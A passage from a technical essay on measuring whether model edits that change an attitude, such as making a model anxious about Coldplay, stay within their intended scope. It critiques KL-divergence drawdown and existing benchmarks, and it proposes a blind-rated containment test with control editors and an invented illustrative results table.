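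PersonalityEdit's drawdown may not provide even this limit. According to Mao, it compares the two models on prepared text, whereas the calculation above assumes replies written by the original model. If the prepared reply about Radiohead begins with cheerful praise, both models will probably predict more praise after a few words, even if the edited model, writing its own reply, would have been much more likely to begin with a worry.

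A drawdown of exactly zero has none of these problems. It means no probability changed on the inputs tested, so the attitude can't have changed there either.

### What the existing controls are good for

When an edit is meant to change a model's attitude to only one topic, other topics are legitimate controls. The only fault here in ConvSent and PersonalityEdit is that most of their controls are easy to pass. For an edit about Coldplay, questions about Radiohead, stadium concerts and Coldplay's singer would make the test much harder.

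KL divergence is also worth keeping because it responds to any change, including broken grammar, altered facts and stray letters, which a rater looking for anxiety might ignore. It requires no judgement about what a reply expresses. Akyürek and colleagues used multiple-choice and short-answer questions in DUnE for a related reason, to make evaluation fast and reliable. Rating attitudes in free text will be slower, and the raters will make mistakes.

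A trait-wide edit such as "be anxious" applies to every topic, so none are left to use as controls. The instruction also doesn't specify whether a list of side effects may sound worried, or whether the model should stay calm when a frightened user asks for reassurance. No dataset can settle these questions, so the developer has to decide what should stay fixed and write it down before testing. Two developers might reasonably choose differently, and the same edited model could then pass one developer's test and fail the other's.

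### A test for containment

A better test would rate the attitude in replies to out-of-scope questions, including questions close to the edit in topic and in disposition. It would also need two controls, an editor that does nothing and one known to change attitudes outside the edit's scope.

Some of these parts already exist. DUnE includes BM25, which always adds an edit to the prompt. BM25's accuracy on the control questions generally fell, so these questions can detect at least one kind of leak. In ConvSent, retrieve-and-prompt behaved almost like an editor that does nothing. Nobody has combined these controls with ratings of attitude.

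For the edit "be anxious about Coldplay", the test could work as follows:

1. The developer writes down the scope. Opinions of Coldplay should sound anxious, whether or not the question names the band. Facts about the band should stay correct and free of added worry. Replies on every other subject should stay as they were, including replies about crowds.
2. The developer writes questions of six kinds: opinions of Coldplay by name, opinions of Coldplay by description, facts about Coldplay, opinions of similar bands, questions about other things that make people anxious, and questions about remote topics such as Ottawa.
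3. The original and edited models each answer every question several times. Raters then see the replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. The raters mark whether each reply sounds anxious. They also rate a few traits that nobody asked to change, such as hostility, and check any facts.
5. The developer compares the two models separately for each kind of question, because a single average could hide a large change in one of them.
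6. The developer repeats the process with an editor that does nothing and with one that adds "answer anxiously" to every prompt.

The next table shows what the results might look like. The figures are invented, and each is the percentage of replies that sound anxious.

| Questions | Wanted result | No edit | Always anxious | Keyword rule | Editor under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldplay by name | Anxious | 10 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
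| Coldplay by description | Anxious | 10 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Facts about Coldplay | No change | 0 | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Radiohead and similar bands | No change | 10 | 90 | 10 | 12 |
| Crowds, flying and exams | No change | 30 | 95 | 30 | 55 |
| Ottawa and other remote topics | No change | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |

The editor under test does well in most rows. It recognises Coldplay from a description, leaves most facts unchanged and barely changes the replies about other bands. It would look excellent on a test like ConvSent's. But replies about crowds, flying and exams are now anxious 55% of the time, up from 30%, so the anxiety has spread further than the developer wanted.

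Drawdown could easily hide this. If we count only whether a reply is anxious, the KL divergence for that row is about 0.13. If one control topic in 200 were like this and the edit didn't change the rest, the average would be about 0.0006, even before averaging over tokens.

The keyword rule misses descriptions of the band and makes factual answers sound nervous, though it doesn't spread anxiety to other subjects. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark that used only the first, fourth and sixth rows.

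The two remaining columns show whether the test works. If the always-anxious editor produced no clear rise in anxiety on the crowd questions, either those questions were badly chosen or the raters couldn't recognise it. For the editor that does nothing, the developer should collect a fresh set of replies from the original model. If the raters found a large difference between these and the original set, their ratings would be too noisy to support a conclusion about any other editor.

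The crowd row also shows why the developer has to define the scope first. If the scope had included crowds, the rise there would count in the editor's favour. Flying and exams would need a separate row, since worrying about concerts gives little reason to become nervous about either.

### Rating the replies

PersonalityEdit's rating prompt would need changes before anyone used it for this test. It has a single score for neuroticism, so an angrier reply about Radiohead could get the same rating as a more anxious one. Separate ratings for anxiety, anger and sadness would show which had changed. The word list for agreeableness also needs correcting, because one printed version contains "dishonest" next to "honest".

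The raters should also be able to mark a reply as neutral, because a plain answer about where a band formed expresses none of PersonalityEdit's three traits. PersonalityEdit's own classifier lacks this option.

A simple word search could supplement the ratings. Of the ten replies that Mitchell and colleagues print from the model edited to be positive about vaccines, five contain the word "positive", which probably came from the edit descriptor. If words from a descriptor became more common in replies about other topics, the developer would have an early sign that the attitude was spreading, although an attitude can also spread without those words.

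Detecting a small shift takes many replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in anxious replies from 20% to 27%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 575 replies from each model for that kind of question. Sixty questions with ten replies each would be roughly enough if all the replies were independent. But replies to the same question tend to be similar, so adding questions would be better than collecting more replies to each.
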